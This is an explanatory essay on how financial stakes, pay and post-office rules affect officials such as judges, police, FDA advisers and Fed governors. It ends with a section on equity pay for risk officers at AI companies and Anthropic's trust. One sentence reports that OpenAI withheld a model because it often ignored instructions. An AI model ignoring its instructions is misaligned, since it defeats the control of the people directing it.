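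Bonuses are also a problem for central banks that decide by committee, because a member can be penalized for a decision he or she opposed. New Zealand moved interest-rate decisions from the governor to a committee under a law passed in 2018, and the FOMC votes on them at the Fed. Under Walsh's contract, an FOMC member who voted against a rate cut and lost eleven to one would still pay the penalty if inflation then rose.

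## Does a financial stake change official decisions?

A government that offers a central banker a bonus for low inflation wants the money to change her decisions. The rules on fees and shares are based on the assumption that money can also change decisions when nobody intends it to. In *Tumey*, Taft did not have to show that money had influenced Mayor Pugh's decisions. But anyone choosing between recusal, a trading rule and an outright ban needs to know how often money does influence officials, and whether small sums are enough.

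No government will pay half its judges per conviction as an experiment, so researchers look for changes in the law or differences in private wealth that let them compare officials who had a financial stake in their decisions with officials who didn't.

### English judges who lost their fees

Until 1799, English judges earned a salary plus fees that litigants paid at each stage of a case. Klerman (2007) reports in *Jurisdictional Competition and the Evolution of the Common Law* that in 1797 fees made up 37 per cent of the income of the Chief Justice of King's Bench, one of the three main common-law courts, and between 13 and 19 per cent of the income of ordinary judges. These judges earned more by hearing more cases, however they decided them, whereas Pugh earned more for deciding a case one way.

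By 1600 a plaintiff could take almost any dispute over a contract, property or an injury to whichever of the three common-law courts he liked. Adam Smith thought competition for fees had made the courts quick and impartial. Klerman argues it made them favour plaintiffs, since a court that was hard on plaintiffs would lose business to the other two. For example, a debtor who repaid a loan but forgot to get a receipt might have to pay again. His best hope was Chancery, a separate court that could order the creditor to drop the lawsuit. Chancery earned fees from defendants like him, and it developed many of the defences that the common-law courts lacked.

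If fees caused the slant towards plaintiffs, it should have shrunk after Parliament took away most judges' fees in 1799. Klerman first compared all the reported cases of 1798 with those of 1800. The share of cases that plaintiffs won fell from 56 to 40 per cent in King's Bench but rose from 54 to 60 per cent in Common Pleas, and the overall fall from 55 to 50 per cent could easily be due to chance. This is a weak test because people consider the judges' habits when deciding whether to settle. When judges become less friendly to plaintiffs, those with doubtful claims settle or give up, and the rest may win about as often as before.

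Klerman then examined the leading contract and injury cases that three modern books cite, reasoning that somebody will eventually take an important new question to court. Plaintiffs won 69 per cent of 302 such cases between 1600 and 1798, and 57 per cent of 203 between 1800 and 1872, a fall that is unlikely to be due to chance.

The timing is less convincing because, on Klerman's figures, the fall came before the fees ended. Plaintiffs won 78 per cent of cases from 1750 to 1774, 54 per cent from 1775 to 1798, and 56 per cent from 1800 to 1824. He attributes the early fall to nine victories for defendants in King's Bench between 1790 and 1795, all taken from one of the three books. Leaving out all nine would raise the figure for 1775 to 1798 to about 66 per cent, but it isn't fair to drop cases because of who won them.

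A second law in 1825 ended the fees of the chief justices of King's Bench and Common Pleas but had no visible effect. Klerman attributes this to each chief being only one of four judges deciding together. That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves the 1799 reform as the only real test, and much else changed in England between the seventeenth century and the railway age.

Judges may still want more cases after fixed salaries replace fees. Klerman and Reilly argue in *Forum Selling* that some salaried judges make the law friendlier to plaintiffs to attract lawsuits, because they want prestige, re-election or benefits for the local area.

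### Police who keep what they seize

Most American states let police departments keep property they seize. Under *civil forfeiture*, police can take cash or a car on suspicion that it is connected to a crime, and the owner usually has to sue to get it back. A police chief in Missouri described the proceeds as "pennies from heaven". The money goes to the department rather than to the officer who made the seizure, so the officer's position resembles that of the mayor of Monroeville, whose court funded the village budget.

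Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok (2019), in *To Serve and Collect*, used records of 31 million arrests by 4,874 police departments in 36 states between 2002 and 2012. In 31 of the states, police could keep at least half of what they seized. Because these states differed from the others in many ways, the researchers tested whether local budget deficits affected arrests differently in the two groups, rather than simply comparing arrest rates. A department that is short of money has more reason to seize property, but only if it can keep the proceeds.

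The effect of deficits did depend on whether police could keep what they seized. In states where they could not, a county deficit larger by 10 per cent of local government spending went with about 12 per cent fewer drug arrests of black people, if the model measures deficits as a fraction of spending, as the size of the results implies. In states where police could keep seizures, the larger deficit went with almost no change. The gap between the two groups of states was similar for Hispanic people, but there was no clear gap for white people. Arrests for drunk driving followed the same pattern, and for prostitution the gap appeared in all three groups.

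Makowsky and colleagues describe this as a rise in arrests when money is tight. Their figures fit a slightly different account, in which deficits normally force police to cut back but income from seizures protects the arrests that produce it. Either way, money affects which crimes police pursue. The researchers also looked at violent crime, which victims usually report and which rarely yields much property. After allowing for drug arrests, they found no clear gap between states where police keep seizures and other states for black or white suspects, and only a weak one for Hispanic suspects. If the states where police keep seizures simply coped better with deficits, the gap should have appeared in violent-crime arrests too.

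The study's main weakness is that its comparison group is only five states, with about 11 per cent of the observations. Something else about those states could explain the result. The paper also calculates its margins of error by county although forfeiture laws vary by state, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. However, police in strict states can sometimes get a share of the money by making a seizure jointly with a federal agency, which would make the measured effect too small.

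Seeking revenue can also draw effort away from other work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. Goldstein, Sances and You find in *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service* that police solve fewer violent crimes in cities that get more of their revenue from fees. They report the same result under several statistical methods, though a city that badly needs the fees may have other troubles that make crimes harder to solve. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, cites a 2019 count of more than 580 municipalities that drew at least a tenth of their budgets from fines, fees and other court revenue.

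Some courts also depend on such money. Makowsky and colleagues mention the criminal court in Orleans Parish, Louisiana, which charged defendants fees for a fund that paid for carpets and the judges' supplementary health insurance. When people questioned the arrangement, the judges replied that the money was "self-generated". This example shows how an institutional stake can become a personal one, but it doesn't show whether the judges convicted more people.

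### Drug advisers with industry ties

The FDA's outside advisers are more like the officials whom share bans cover. They vote on whether a drug is safe and effective enough to approve, and some own drug company shares or earn consulting fees from the industry. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined transcripts of 221 FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one adviser disclosed a financial tie at 73 per cent of the meetings.

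Only 76 meetings had a suitable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug, and 34 of those votes were unanimous. In the contested votes, advisers with a tie to any affected company were 1.10 times as likely to support the drug as colleagues without ties at the same meeting. Ties to the drug's competitors accounted for this increase. Advisers with those ties were 1.20 times as likely to support the drug, whereas advisers with ties to its maker, the *sponsor*, were 0.74 times as likely. The last figure comes from 11 meetings, and the true value could plausibly lie between 0.39 and 1.39.

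The researchers checked the result with a simulation. They set the chance that an adviser with a tie would vote yes equal to the share of advisers without ties who voted yes at the same meeting. After 100,000 rounds of simulated votes, they expected between 23.5 and 34.5 yes votes from advisers with ties to competitors, who had actually cast 36.

Excluding every adviser with a financial tie would not have changed any recommendation. It would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8. In testimony published by the consumer group CSPI (2024), Lurie himself called the relationship between ties and votes "small".

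A much better known meeting took place in 2005, just after the study period, when the committee considered three painkillers. Advisers who had consulted for the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56 per cent for the other advisers. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs. Reporters wrote about the meeting because the result was so striking, which makes it a poor guide to the usual effect.

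In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers on 1,168 questions between 1997 and 2011. She separated advisers whose only ties were to the sponsor from those with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors.

Lurie and colleagues compare the chances of a yes vote, while Pham-Kanter compares the odds (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no). The table puts both results on the same scale by assuming that 60 per cent of advisers without ties vote for a drug.

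| Adviser's tie | Study | Reported ratio | Share voting yes | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any affected company | Lurie and colleagues | 1.10 | 66% | Yes |
| A competitor | Lurie and colleagues | 1.20 | 72% | Yes |
| The sponsor | Lurie and colleagues | 0.74 | 44% | No |
| The sponsor only | Pham-Kanter | 1.49 (odds) | 69% | Yes |
| The sponsor and competitors | Pham-Kanter | 1.16 (odds) | 64% | No |
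| The sponsor's advisory board only | Pham-Kanter | 4.97 (odds) | 88% | Yes |

Pham-Kanter concludes that exclusive ties are associated with a bias towards the sponsor, but mixed ties are not. A plausible reason is that an adviser who consults for both a drug's maker and its main rival helps one client and harms the other whichever way she votes, and can afford to lose either. "Not all ties are alike," Pham-Kanter told Relias Media, a publisher for health professionals, warning that simply counting ties would exclude some good advisers along with the bad.

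The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks. One result is statistically significant and the other is not, but that does not show that the two differ. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that chance could easily produce a gap as large as the one between 1.49 and 1.16. The result for advisory boards is much larger but also imprecise, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 15 by the same kind of calculation.

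### Experts who might have voted that way anyway

Drug companies choose leading specialists as consultants. These doctors treat the sickest patients and may have run trials of similar drugs. One who sits on a committee may vote for a new drug because she knows more about it than the other members, or because she has spent her career among people who are enthusiastic about drugs, and in either case she would have voted for it without the money.

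This could produce the whole effect in the first study. On a hypothetical panel of ten heart specialists and ten statisticians, money influences nobody, but each specialist has an 80 per cent chance of voting yes and each statistician a 50 per cent chance. Companies have hired five of the specialists and one of the statisticians.

- The six advisers with ties cast 4.5 yes votes on average, or 75 per cent.
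- The fourteen without ties cast 8.5 on average, or 61 per cent.

Advisers with ties are therefore about 1.24 times as likely to vote yes as advisers without ties, even though the money has no effect on their votes. That ratio is larger than either of the ratios above 1 that Lurie and colleagues found.

The competitor result points in this direction too. If money influenced advisers' decisions, an adviser with a stake in a rival company should be *less* willing to approve the drug, unless she thinks a lenient committee will help the rival later. The FDA made this objection in a reply that Golec and Vernon (2009) quote at length in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?* Lurie and colleagues had accepted that advisers with a tie to any company might simply be friendlier to the industry.

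The advisers Pham-Kanter studied tended to favour their own sponsor, as we would expect if money influenced them. But companies choose who sits on their advisory boards, and they have good reason to invite doctors who already like their drugs, so the payments may not explain the tendency.

Other flaws would make the studies understate the influence of money. The FDA excludes the advisers whose interests worry it most. According to Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues, it reviews current financial interests and past relationships separately, and can exclude an adviser on either ground. The votes that researchers count therefore come from people the agency had already judged safe enough. An adviser with ties might also persuade colleagues who have none, and a comparison within the same meeting would miss that effect. Lurie and colleagues tested for this by checking whether committees with more conflicted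 members were more favorable to drugs, and found no relationship.

A study can isolate the effect of money only if payments start or stop for reasons unrelated to the recipient's opinions. It could follow the same advisers for years and compare their votes on a company's drugs before, during and after the company paid them. If a doctor was just as favourable before her first payment, the payment did not make her so. But if she became more favourable only after it, the company may have started paying her because her view was already changing. The clearest evidence would come from a merger or budget cut that ended a whole advisory board at once, since the company would not have chosen which doctors to stop paying. The judges Klerman studied lost their fees in this way, and the rounding of SEC salaries that Kalmenovitz studied was similar.

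Inherited shares would offer a comparable test for officials, because the heir did not choose the company. Judges offer another, because courts often assign cases at random. In *The Wall Street Journal*'s count, judges who held shares ruled in favour of their own interest about two-thirds of the time. If companies won 60 per cent of similar cases before judges without shares in the same courthouses, the shareholding judges would look biased by about 7 percentage points. If companies won two-thirds of those cases too, the apparent bias would disappear. Many of the shareholding judges said they had not known what they owned. If those judges favoured their companies as much as the judges who did know, the shares could not be the reason.

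### Biased decisions, profitable trades and lost trust

Officials' financial interests can lead to biased decisions, profitable trades on inside knowledge and a loss of public trust. Each of these problems can occur without the other two, so evidence of one does not prove another, though people often use it that way. The three problems also call for different rules.

An SEC lawyer might sell her shares in a company a week before the agency sues it and avoid a $3,000 loss when the price drops. A researcher who compares her return with the market's can see that she did well, but not whether her shares influenced the lawsuit. The suit may have been entirely justified, and she may have had no say in it. The remedy for such well-timed sales is a trading rule like the Fed's notice period. Her sale could even be innocent, since it would look the same as one based on inside knowledge if the agency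 had told her to sell before she joined the case. A study of officials' trading profits therefore has to separate the sales they chose from those their employer required.

Bias can also occur without any trading, and only a study of decisions could detect it. For example, an adviser might vote for a drug because she owns shares in its maker, and then keep the shares.

People can lose trust in officials even if nobody did anything wrong. RAPS reported in 2026 that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had repeatedly claimed that past relationships with drug companies give advisory committees serious conflicts of interest, and that he had fired members of federal committees over the past year. His claims are evidence that distrust has consequences, but not that the members' votes were biased. In March 2026, GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* called for the FDA to be more open about how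 it decides who has a conflict.

Direct measurements of trust are hard to interpret. Lurie and colleagues cite an FDA survey of people who attended committee meetings, in which 59 per cent were satisfied with the procedures for handling conflicts, 27 per cent were in between and 11 per cent were dissatisfied. But these people probably know more about the procedures than most of the public, and many may have business with the FDA. A survey of the general public before and after a share ban would be more useful, particularly if it asked whether people had heard of the ban.

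A policy that reduces one of the three problems can also worsen another. A rule that makes officials disclose every tie may reduce bias, because they know others are watching, but still lower trust by revealing conflicts nobody knew about. *The Wall Street Journal* needed the judges' disclosure reports to find its 685 cases.

### How much can a small holding matter?

The studies of advisers cover fairly modest stakes, because the FDA excludes people with the largest ones. In the period that Lurie and colleagues studied, it automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company, or with more than 15 per cent of their wealth in such investments. By 2009, according to Golec and Vernon, advisers could get a waiver only if their conflicting interests totalled no more than $50,000. In Lurie and colleagues' study, only 30 per cent of the investments that committee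 members disclosed with a value were above $25,000.

A study of one committee over roughly 25 years found similar amounts. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug Advisory Committee meetings* counted 476 votes, of which 74 involved a conflict of interest. Shares or other equity made up 42 per cent of these conflicts. Conflicts of any kind were most often worth between $10,000 and $49,999, and about a fifth were worth less than $10,000. All the advisers with conflicts had waivers and could vote.

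So the weak effects in the first study come from stakes fairly similar to those that share bans forbid. But its results combine shares with consulting fees, and the two may work differently. A company knows which officials it pays as consultants and can stop hiring them. It probably doesn't know that an official owns $10,000 of its shares, so that official has no relationship with the company to protect. Pham-Kanter's largest effect was for advisory boards and shouldn't be read as evidence about shares.

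Golec and Vernon studied how much money depends on a committee's vote by examining share prices around 24 committee meetings in 2006. The FDA gave Vernon financial support for the work. For the 14 meetings on general topics, the companies' shares did an average of 0.09 per cent worse than expected over three days, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The 10 meetings about particular drugs had some measurable effects on the share prices of the 12 companies involved, mostly small falls.

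An average like this can hide large effects. Suppose a small company is worth $100 million if its drug wins approval and $60 million if it fails, and investors think each outcome equally likely. They will value it at $80 million. If the committee's vote settles the matter, a yes raises the price by 25 per cent and a no lowers it by the same amount. Across many such companies the average change is zero, although every vote matters greatly to the shareholders. Golec and Vernon therefore also looked at each meeting separately, but 12 companies in one year are too few to rule out occasional effects as large as the 20 per cent fall in Aurinia's shares after a single LinkedIn post.

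An adviser with $10,000 in the small company would be $5,000 better off after a yes than after a no. If her vote has a one in ten chance of deciding the matter, voting yes is worth $500 to her on average. If she instead had $10,000 in a large manufacturer whose value would change by only half a per cent, voting yes would be worth $5. An FDA reviewer who handles the application has more influence than one adviser among a dozen, so a favourable decision is worth more to her, but the size of her holding still limits her gain.

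The NRC's ban applies even to a single share. If a share costs $100 and a licensing decision moves its price by a fifth, an inspector who owns one gains or loses $20. The Georgia magistrate who admitted thinking about his $5 fee collected it thousands of times, but the inspector would gain or lose her $20 only once. These studies give little reason to think she would care about that amount, so the case for including her share in the ban rests on public confidence and the convenience of not tracking what each holding is worth.

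## What the rules cost in pay, recruitment and later careers

Making an inspector sell a single share does little harm if she doesn't mind. But an official who accepts a fixed salary, sells her shares and agrees to limits on her next job may give up a great deal, and the ablest candidates may have the most to lose. If enough of them turn down the job, the government will be left with officials who have no personal stake in their decisions but are not very good at their jobs.

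### What the offices pay

The salaries below are for 2026. U.S. Courts publishes judges' pay, and the Federal Reserve publishes its governors' pay, last updated in May. *Updated Guidance* (Hinton, 2025), a memo from the government's personnel office, gives the range for agency heads. The president's yearly pay order, published in the Federal Register as *Adjustments of Certain Rates of Pay* (2025), gives the range for career executives.

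| Office | Salary in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chief Justice | $320,700 |
| Other Supreme Court justices | $306,600 |
| Circuit judge (appeals) | $264,900 |
| District judge (trials) | $249,900 |
| Chair of the Fed | $203,500 |
| Other Fed governors | $183,100 |
| Heads and members of most regulatory agencies | $158,500 to $183,100 |
| Career senior executives | $151,661 to $228,000 |

A federal district judge now earns $46,400 more than the chair of the Fed, after earning about $25,700 less in 2013. Since then, the *Beer* ruling has restored the raises that judges had missed, while Congress has frozen political appointees' pay at almost the same level. The freeze prevents the chair from receiving his official rate of $253,100, and it means a career executive can earn $44,900 more than the agency head she works for. Members of Congress still earn $174,000, the same as a district judge earned before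 the courts applied *Beer*.

The best comparison with private pay dates from 2005, when the average partner at a prominent Chicago law firm earned $2.12 million, about twelve times the $171,800 earned by a circuit judge in the same city, according to Baker (2008), in *Should We Pay Federal Circuit Judges More*. Even if partners' pay had not risen since, it would still be eight times a circuit judge's salary today. In January 2007 the New York Times reported that some firms paid lawyers straight out of law school up to $175,000, when an experienced district judge earned $165,200. These are elite firms, and most lawyers earn far less. Regulators are harder to compare because a reactor engineer or a drug reviewer has no single obvious alternative career.

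### The chief justice's "constitutional crisis"

Chief Justice Roberts devoted the Supreme Court's *2006 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2007) to judges' pay and called Congress's failure to raise it a "constitutional crisis". He wrote that district judges earned 21 per cent more than the deans of top law schools in 1969, but only about half as much by 2006. Thirty-eight judges had left the bench in six years, 17 of them in the last two years.

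Roberts argued that low pay undermines life tenure even if nobody threatens to dismiss judges, because a judge who expects to leave for a law firm in a few years is less independent than the Constitution intended. He also worried that the share of judges who came from private practice had fallen from roughly 65 per cent under President Eisenhower, in the 1950s, to less than 40 per cent by 2006. He feared a bench made up of people too rich to care about the salary and people for whom it was a pay rise.

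His figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, pointed out that most of the 38 had retired rather than resigned, according to the ABA Journal's *A judge and his son undermine arguments for higher judicial pay*. The ABA Journal's *Prof: Pay Raise for Judges Hard to Justify* reports that the law professor Scott Baker counted only 15 judges out of 810 who had left before retirement in seven years, or about one in 380 each year.

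Roberts also said that judges' pay had lost 23.9 per cent of its buying power since 1969. But judges' pay moves in jumps, so the measured loss depends heavily on the starting year. Richard Posner (2007), in *Judicial Salaries*, noted that the 1991 rise left district judges earning 40 per cent more than two years earlier. Roberts's starting point came just after a similar jump, when Congress raised district judges' pay from $30,000 to $40,000. Measured from 1968, the loss is roughly 5 per cent.

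### Do better-paid judges judge better?

Low pay may well change who becomes a judge, but litigants suffer only if the replacements are worse. Baker tried to test this for circuit judges. They all earn about the same, so he compared them by the gap between each judge's salary and what law firm partners earned in her region.

Suppose two judges each earn $170,000, but law firm partners average $1.2 million in the first judge's region and $500,000 in the second's. The first judge gave up about $1 million a year to take the job, and the second gave up $330,000. If the money mattered to both, the first must have wanted something else from the job very badly, and her work might show what it was. If she wanted power over policy, she would probably vote with her party more often and cite the other party's judges less. If she wanted an easier life, she would probably take longer over her opinions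 and write fewer dissents, which are extra work.

Baker found that judges who had given up a lot of pay to take the job worked much like those who had given up little. They voted the same way in controversial cases, decided them as quickly and wrote opinions that other judges cited about as often. They dissented slightly less, an effect he calls "practically trivial". His explanation is that plenty of similar people want the job. If low pay cuts the pool from 500 interchangeable candidates to 250 and the president needs ten, the smaller pool will make no difference to the courts.

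The method assigns the same estimated pay gap to a star litigator and a career prosecutor in the same city, although one gave up far more than the other. Such errors tend to make a real effect harder to detect. Critics quoted by the ABA Journal also doubted that such measures capture quality, and an opinion can be prompt, widely cited and wrong. The study also cannot show what would happen if Congress paid judges $2 million.

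In *Are Judges Overpaid* (2009), Choi, Gulati and Eric Posner argue that higher pay improves judging only if someone can punish judges for poor work, or if the appointments process reliably screens out weak candidates. Becker and Stigler's remedy for bribes also depends on the threat of dismissal, but a federal judge can't lose her salary for mediocre work. Choi, Gulati and Posner also compared high court judges across the fifty states, where salaries differ. Higher pay had no effect on the judges' independence, the number of opinions they wrote or how strong those opinions were, according to Baker's summary in the Los Angeles Times article *A raise that's hard to justify*.

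In *How Much Should Judges Be Paid*, Anderson and Helland (2012) studied how pay affects who becomes a judge and who leaves the bench. They compared salaries and outside opportunities across states for state appeal judges from 1977 to 2007. Better pay made judges a little less likely to leave and slightly changed the backgrounds of those who joined. In a more limited analysis, they found that trial judges in California were far more sensitive to pay.

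That last result matters because Roberts was most worried about trial judges, and the reassuring studies are mostly about appeal courts. Stephen Larson, a federal trial judge in California with seven children, resigned in 2009, saying he could not support his family on $169,300, according to Above the Law's *Judicial Pay* (2009). But Baker cites work by Albert Yoon, who examined retirements among federal trial and appeal judges from 1945 to 2000 and found that they stayed about as long as ever while their real pay rose and fell.

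The dispute continues in the states. In March 2026 Maryland's judiciary asked the Maryland General Assembly (2026) for higher salaries to attract good candidates. Twelve of the 124 seats on its District Court were vacant, but none of the 176 on its Circuit Court were, so a general shortage of willing lawyers probably doesn't fully explain the vacancies.

### Do share bans put recruits off?

For most people, a share ban should cost much less than the pay cut. A scientist who earns $300,000 in industry and owns $100,000 of drug shares would lose $140,000 in the first year alone by joining the FDA at $160,000. She would also have to swap her shares for a broad fund, but usually without an immediate tax bill, and the fund may do just as well.

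A trading ban hurts an appointee more if she owns something she cannot easily sell, such as a stake in a private start-up, or if her husband's employer pays him partly in banned shares. The family then has to give up something valuable, or she has to turn down the job.

There is little evidence on how often people turn down jobs because of trading bans. The Fed official's worry that stricter trading rules would put people off was only a prediction, and the audit of the NRC's ban counted missing certificates, not rejected job offers. Perhaps the best hint is that the FDA and the NRC exempt most outside advisers. Both agencies seem to expect that a ban would drive away experts who have other work, though an exemption doesn't show that they are right.

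The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could test fairly cheaply whether its ban on owning utility shares discourages engineers from taking promotions. In its main reactor offices, a promotion can bring an engineer under the ban. If engineers who own utility shares turn down such promotions more often than colleagues who own none, the ban is probably the reason.

### The next job

A fixed salary keeps an official disinterested only while she expects to keep living on it. Suppose a regulator earns $183,100 a year for four years and then $800,000 a year for ten years at a company she used to regulate. More than nine-tenths of her income over those fourteen years comes from the company. Even without shares or a bonus, she has a large financial reason to consider what the company wants.

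Governments use *cooling-off rules* to limit what officials may do after they leave office. The main American statute, section 207 of Title 18, mostly restricts whom former officials may contact, not whom they may work for.

| Who | What she may not do for a new employer | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Any executive-branch official | Contact the government about a specific case or contract she worked on personally | For life |
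| Any executive-branch official | Contact the government about a case or contract under her authority in her last year | Two years |
| A senior official | Contact her old agency to influence any official decision | One year |
| A cabinet secretary | Contact her old department, or senior appointees elsewhere | Two years |

A drug reviewer can therefore join a manufacturer immediately after leaving the FDA and advise it on how to win approval, as long as someone else contacts the agency. For many senior staff, the one-year rule starts at a salary of $197,200, according to FEDweek. Those paid less can avoid it, which is presumably why Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found so many salaries just below the threshold.

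Under the Fed's stronger rule, a governor who leaves before her term ends may not work for a Federal Reserve member bank for two years, but one who serves her full term can start at once. This gives governors a reason to stay and a reason not to court banks.

Section 207 doesn't cover judges, but their pension gives them a different reason to stay. A judge can retire on full salary for life if she is at least 65, has served at least ten years, and has an age and years of service that add up to at least 80. If she leaves at 64, she gets no pension. Twenty years of a district judge's pension would be worth about $5 million at today's salary, so it works much like the forfeitable pension that Becker and Stigler proposed. Michael Luttig, an appeals judge, still left at 52 to become Boeing's top lawyer. FindLaw's *Underpaid and Overworked* cited an estimate that he would have earned $3.2 million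 as a judge over his working life, and predicted that Boeing would pay him that much within a few years.

### Lenient or tough?

The revolving door could make regulators either more lenient or tougher. People usually assume that it makes them lenient, because regulators don't want to annoy a future employer. But if employers want someone who knows the rules thoroughly and wins difficult cases, regulators might become tougher, since winning such cases is the best way to show that they have those skills.

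Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied American patent examiners, who decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and the effect was strongest in years when those firms were hiring. They were also generous to other firms that might have hired them but didn't. This pattern is hard to explain by friendship with one employer and fits well with examiners looking for jobs.

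Ed deHaan and colleagues studied SEC trial lawyers who brought accounting cases, many of whom later joined private law firms. Overall, those who left for firms that defend such cases had been more aggressive at the SEC, though the researchers found signs of leniency in some groups.

The two results are compatible because the prospective employers differ. A law firm loses nothing when an SEC lawyer wins a large penalty from a company, and it may gain because frightened companies buy more legal advice. But a firm that wants a patent loses directly when the examiner rejects its application. An FDA reviewer who hopes to join a drug manufacturer, or an NRC engineer who hopes to join a reactor developer, looks more like the patent examiner, so leniency is the greater worry at those agencies. Applying the finding about SEC lawyers to them would require a separate study.

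Officials who act tough to help their careers aren't disinterested either. A lawyer who sues a blameless company to show off her skill has let money influence her decision, and so has an official who complicates a rule because she plans to sell advice about it.

A longer cooling-off period reduces both temptations, but it also deters some recruits. The length that works best for a 60-year-old may keep out the younger people an agency most needs. A 35-year-old who would join for five years to learn the trade, for example, may not come if she then has to spend two years outside her field.

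### Who can afford to serve?

Roberts feared a bench divided between the wealthy and people for whom the job is a pay rise, and the same concern applies to regulators and central bankers. Someone with $50 million can sell whatever the rules require, as Kevin Warsh did on a larger scale, and the salary will matter little to them. A university researcher with $20,000 in savings has little to sell and may earn more than before. The rules are hardest on people in between, such as a lawyer or engineer with a large mortgage, three children and most of her wealth in her employer's shares.

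Baker's results suggest that this may not matter much for the quality of appeal judges' work, but it raises another problem at the Fed. The trading rules there restrict which assets governors may own, not how much they may hold in broad funds. If a vote on interest rates lifts the stock market by 1 per cent, a governor with $50 million in those funds gains $500,000, more than two and a half years' salary, while one with $200,000 gains $2,000. So if strict rules and modest pay favour rich candidates, governors will also tend to have more money at stake in each decision.

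Higher salaries would widen the choice of candidates for a small sum. Paying all seven Fed governors $1 million each would cost an extra $5.7 million a year. Baker recounts Richard Posner's warning that better pay could backfire by making judgeships more valuable as rewards for senators' friends. The same could happen with seats at the Fed. Members of Congress would also have to vote for salaries more than five times their own.

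## How AI companies pay and protect the people who judge risk

A $1 million salary would look modest at Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. When the company went public in November 2026, its staff held options and stock awards worth an average of about $44 million each. Some of them are *risk officers*, meaning anyone at an AI company whose job is to judge whether a model is safe to train or release.

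A risk officer's work is like an FDA reviewer's. She tests a new model for dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network, and advises whether to release it. Holding a model back can be expensive. In autumn 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 because it was unreliable and often ignored instructions, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Unlike the FDA reviewer, who works for the government, the risk officer works for the company that wants to sell the product.

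### Pay in shares

Anthropic pays its staff largely in *equity*, which means shares, or rights to shares, in the company. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) reports that personnel costs were $1.711 billion in one recent quarter and that nearly two-thirds of this was stock-based pay. The true proportion is probably higher, because many employees also have *restricted stock units*, which are promises of shares once they have worked for long enough. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) explains that Anthropic planned to start counting the cost of these units only in the quarter of its stock market listing.

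The average of $44 million per employee comes from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026). On 30 September, Anthropic had 5,300 employees, and its outstanding options and stock units covered about 2.8 billion shares, worth $232.5 billion at the listing price of $83. Option holders must pay an average of $2.91 a share to exercise their options, which lowers the average to about $43 million per employee. A few early employees may hold much of the total, and the figures combine risk officers with engineers and sales staff.

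Suppose a risk officer owns $10 million of her company's shares and is deciding whether to recommend delaying a new model by three months. If the delay would lower the share price by 2 per cent, it would cost her $200,000, which is more than a Fed governor earns in a year. The NRC, by contrast, would make one of its senior reactor engineers sell even one share in a company it regulates.

Shares also give her a reason to be careful. If a model she had approved caused a disaster and the share price fell by half, she would lose $5 million. But harm to other people lowers the share price only to the extent that the company ends up paying for it, through lawsuits or lost customers. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) argues similarly that customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over harm to them, but most members of the public have no contract with it, so they cannot charge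 it for harm.

The founders have far more at stake. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had about 245 million shares on 30 September, and his six co-founders each had nearly as many, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At $83 a share, his were worth about $20 billion, so a 1 per cent change in the price would change their value by about $204 million. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* (2026) reports that the company doubled his annual salary to $1.4 million in July.

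Much less is known about what risk officers earn at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which also sells advertising, cloud computing and many other products. A risk officer with $10 million of Alphabet shares would therefore probably lose less if a single model were delayed than her counterpart at Anthropic would.

### Limits on selling

Anthropic let employees sell 10 per cent of their shares on the day of the listing, and will let them sell another 35 per cent after its first quarterly results in early 2027. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that most employees must then use a *10b5-1 plan*, which sets the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale in writing. An employee can set up a plan only during a five-day window around each quarterly report, and must then wait at least 30 days before selling. Anthropic makes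 many employees wait 60 days.

Like the Fed's 45 days' notice, this rule stops a risk officer who learns that a model has failed a safety test from quickly selling her shares before investors find out. Companies usually reserve such plans for senior executives. A wealth manager who advises Anthropic employees told Business Insider that the wider rule could let executives discuss sensitive matters with staff more freely, which should help risk officers do their jobs.

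However, the limits make a risk officer keep shares that she might prefer to sell. If she had $10 million of them at the listing and the price stayed the same, she could sell $1 million on the first day and $3.5 million after the first results, and would still hold $5.5 million. By contrast, an NRC engineer who starts a covered job has 90 days to sell everything.

Some employees have reduced their own stake by pledging shares to charity. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, they get votes on certain special matters in return, roughly in proportion to their pledges. A risk officer who has pledged 80 per cent of her shares has much less to gain personally from a higher share price, though she may still want her charity to receive more.

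### Anthropic's disinterested trustees

Anthropic also has a body whose members own no shares in it, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the Trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014, became the fourth of five planned trustees. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it wrote that trustees are paid only for their time and service and take no share of the profits. Anthropic presumably pays them itself, since the Trust's special share carries no right to any money.

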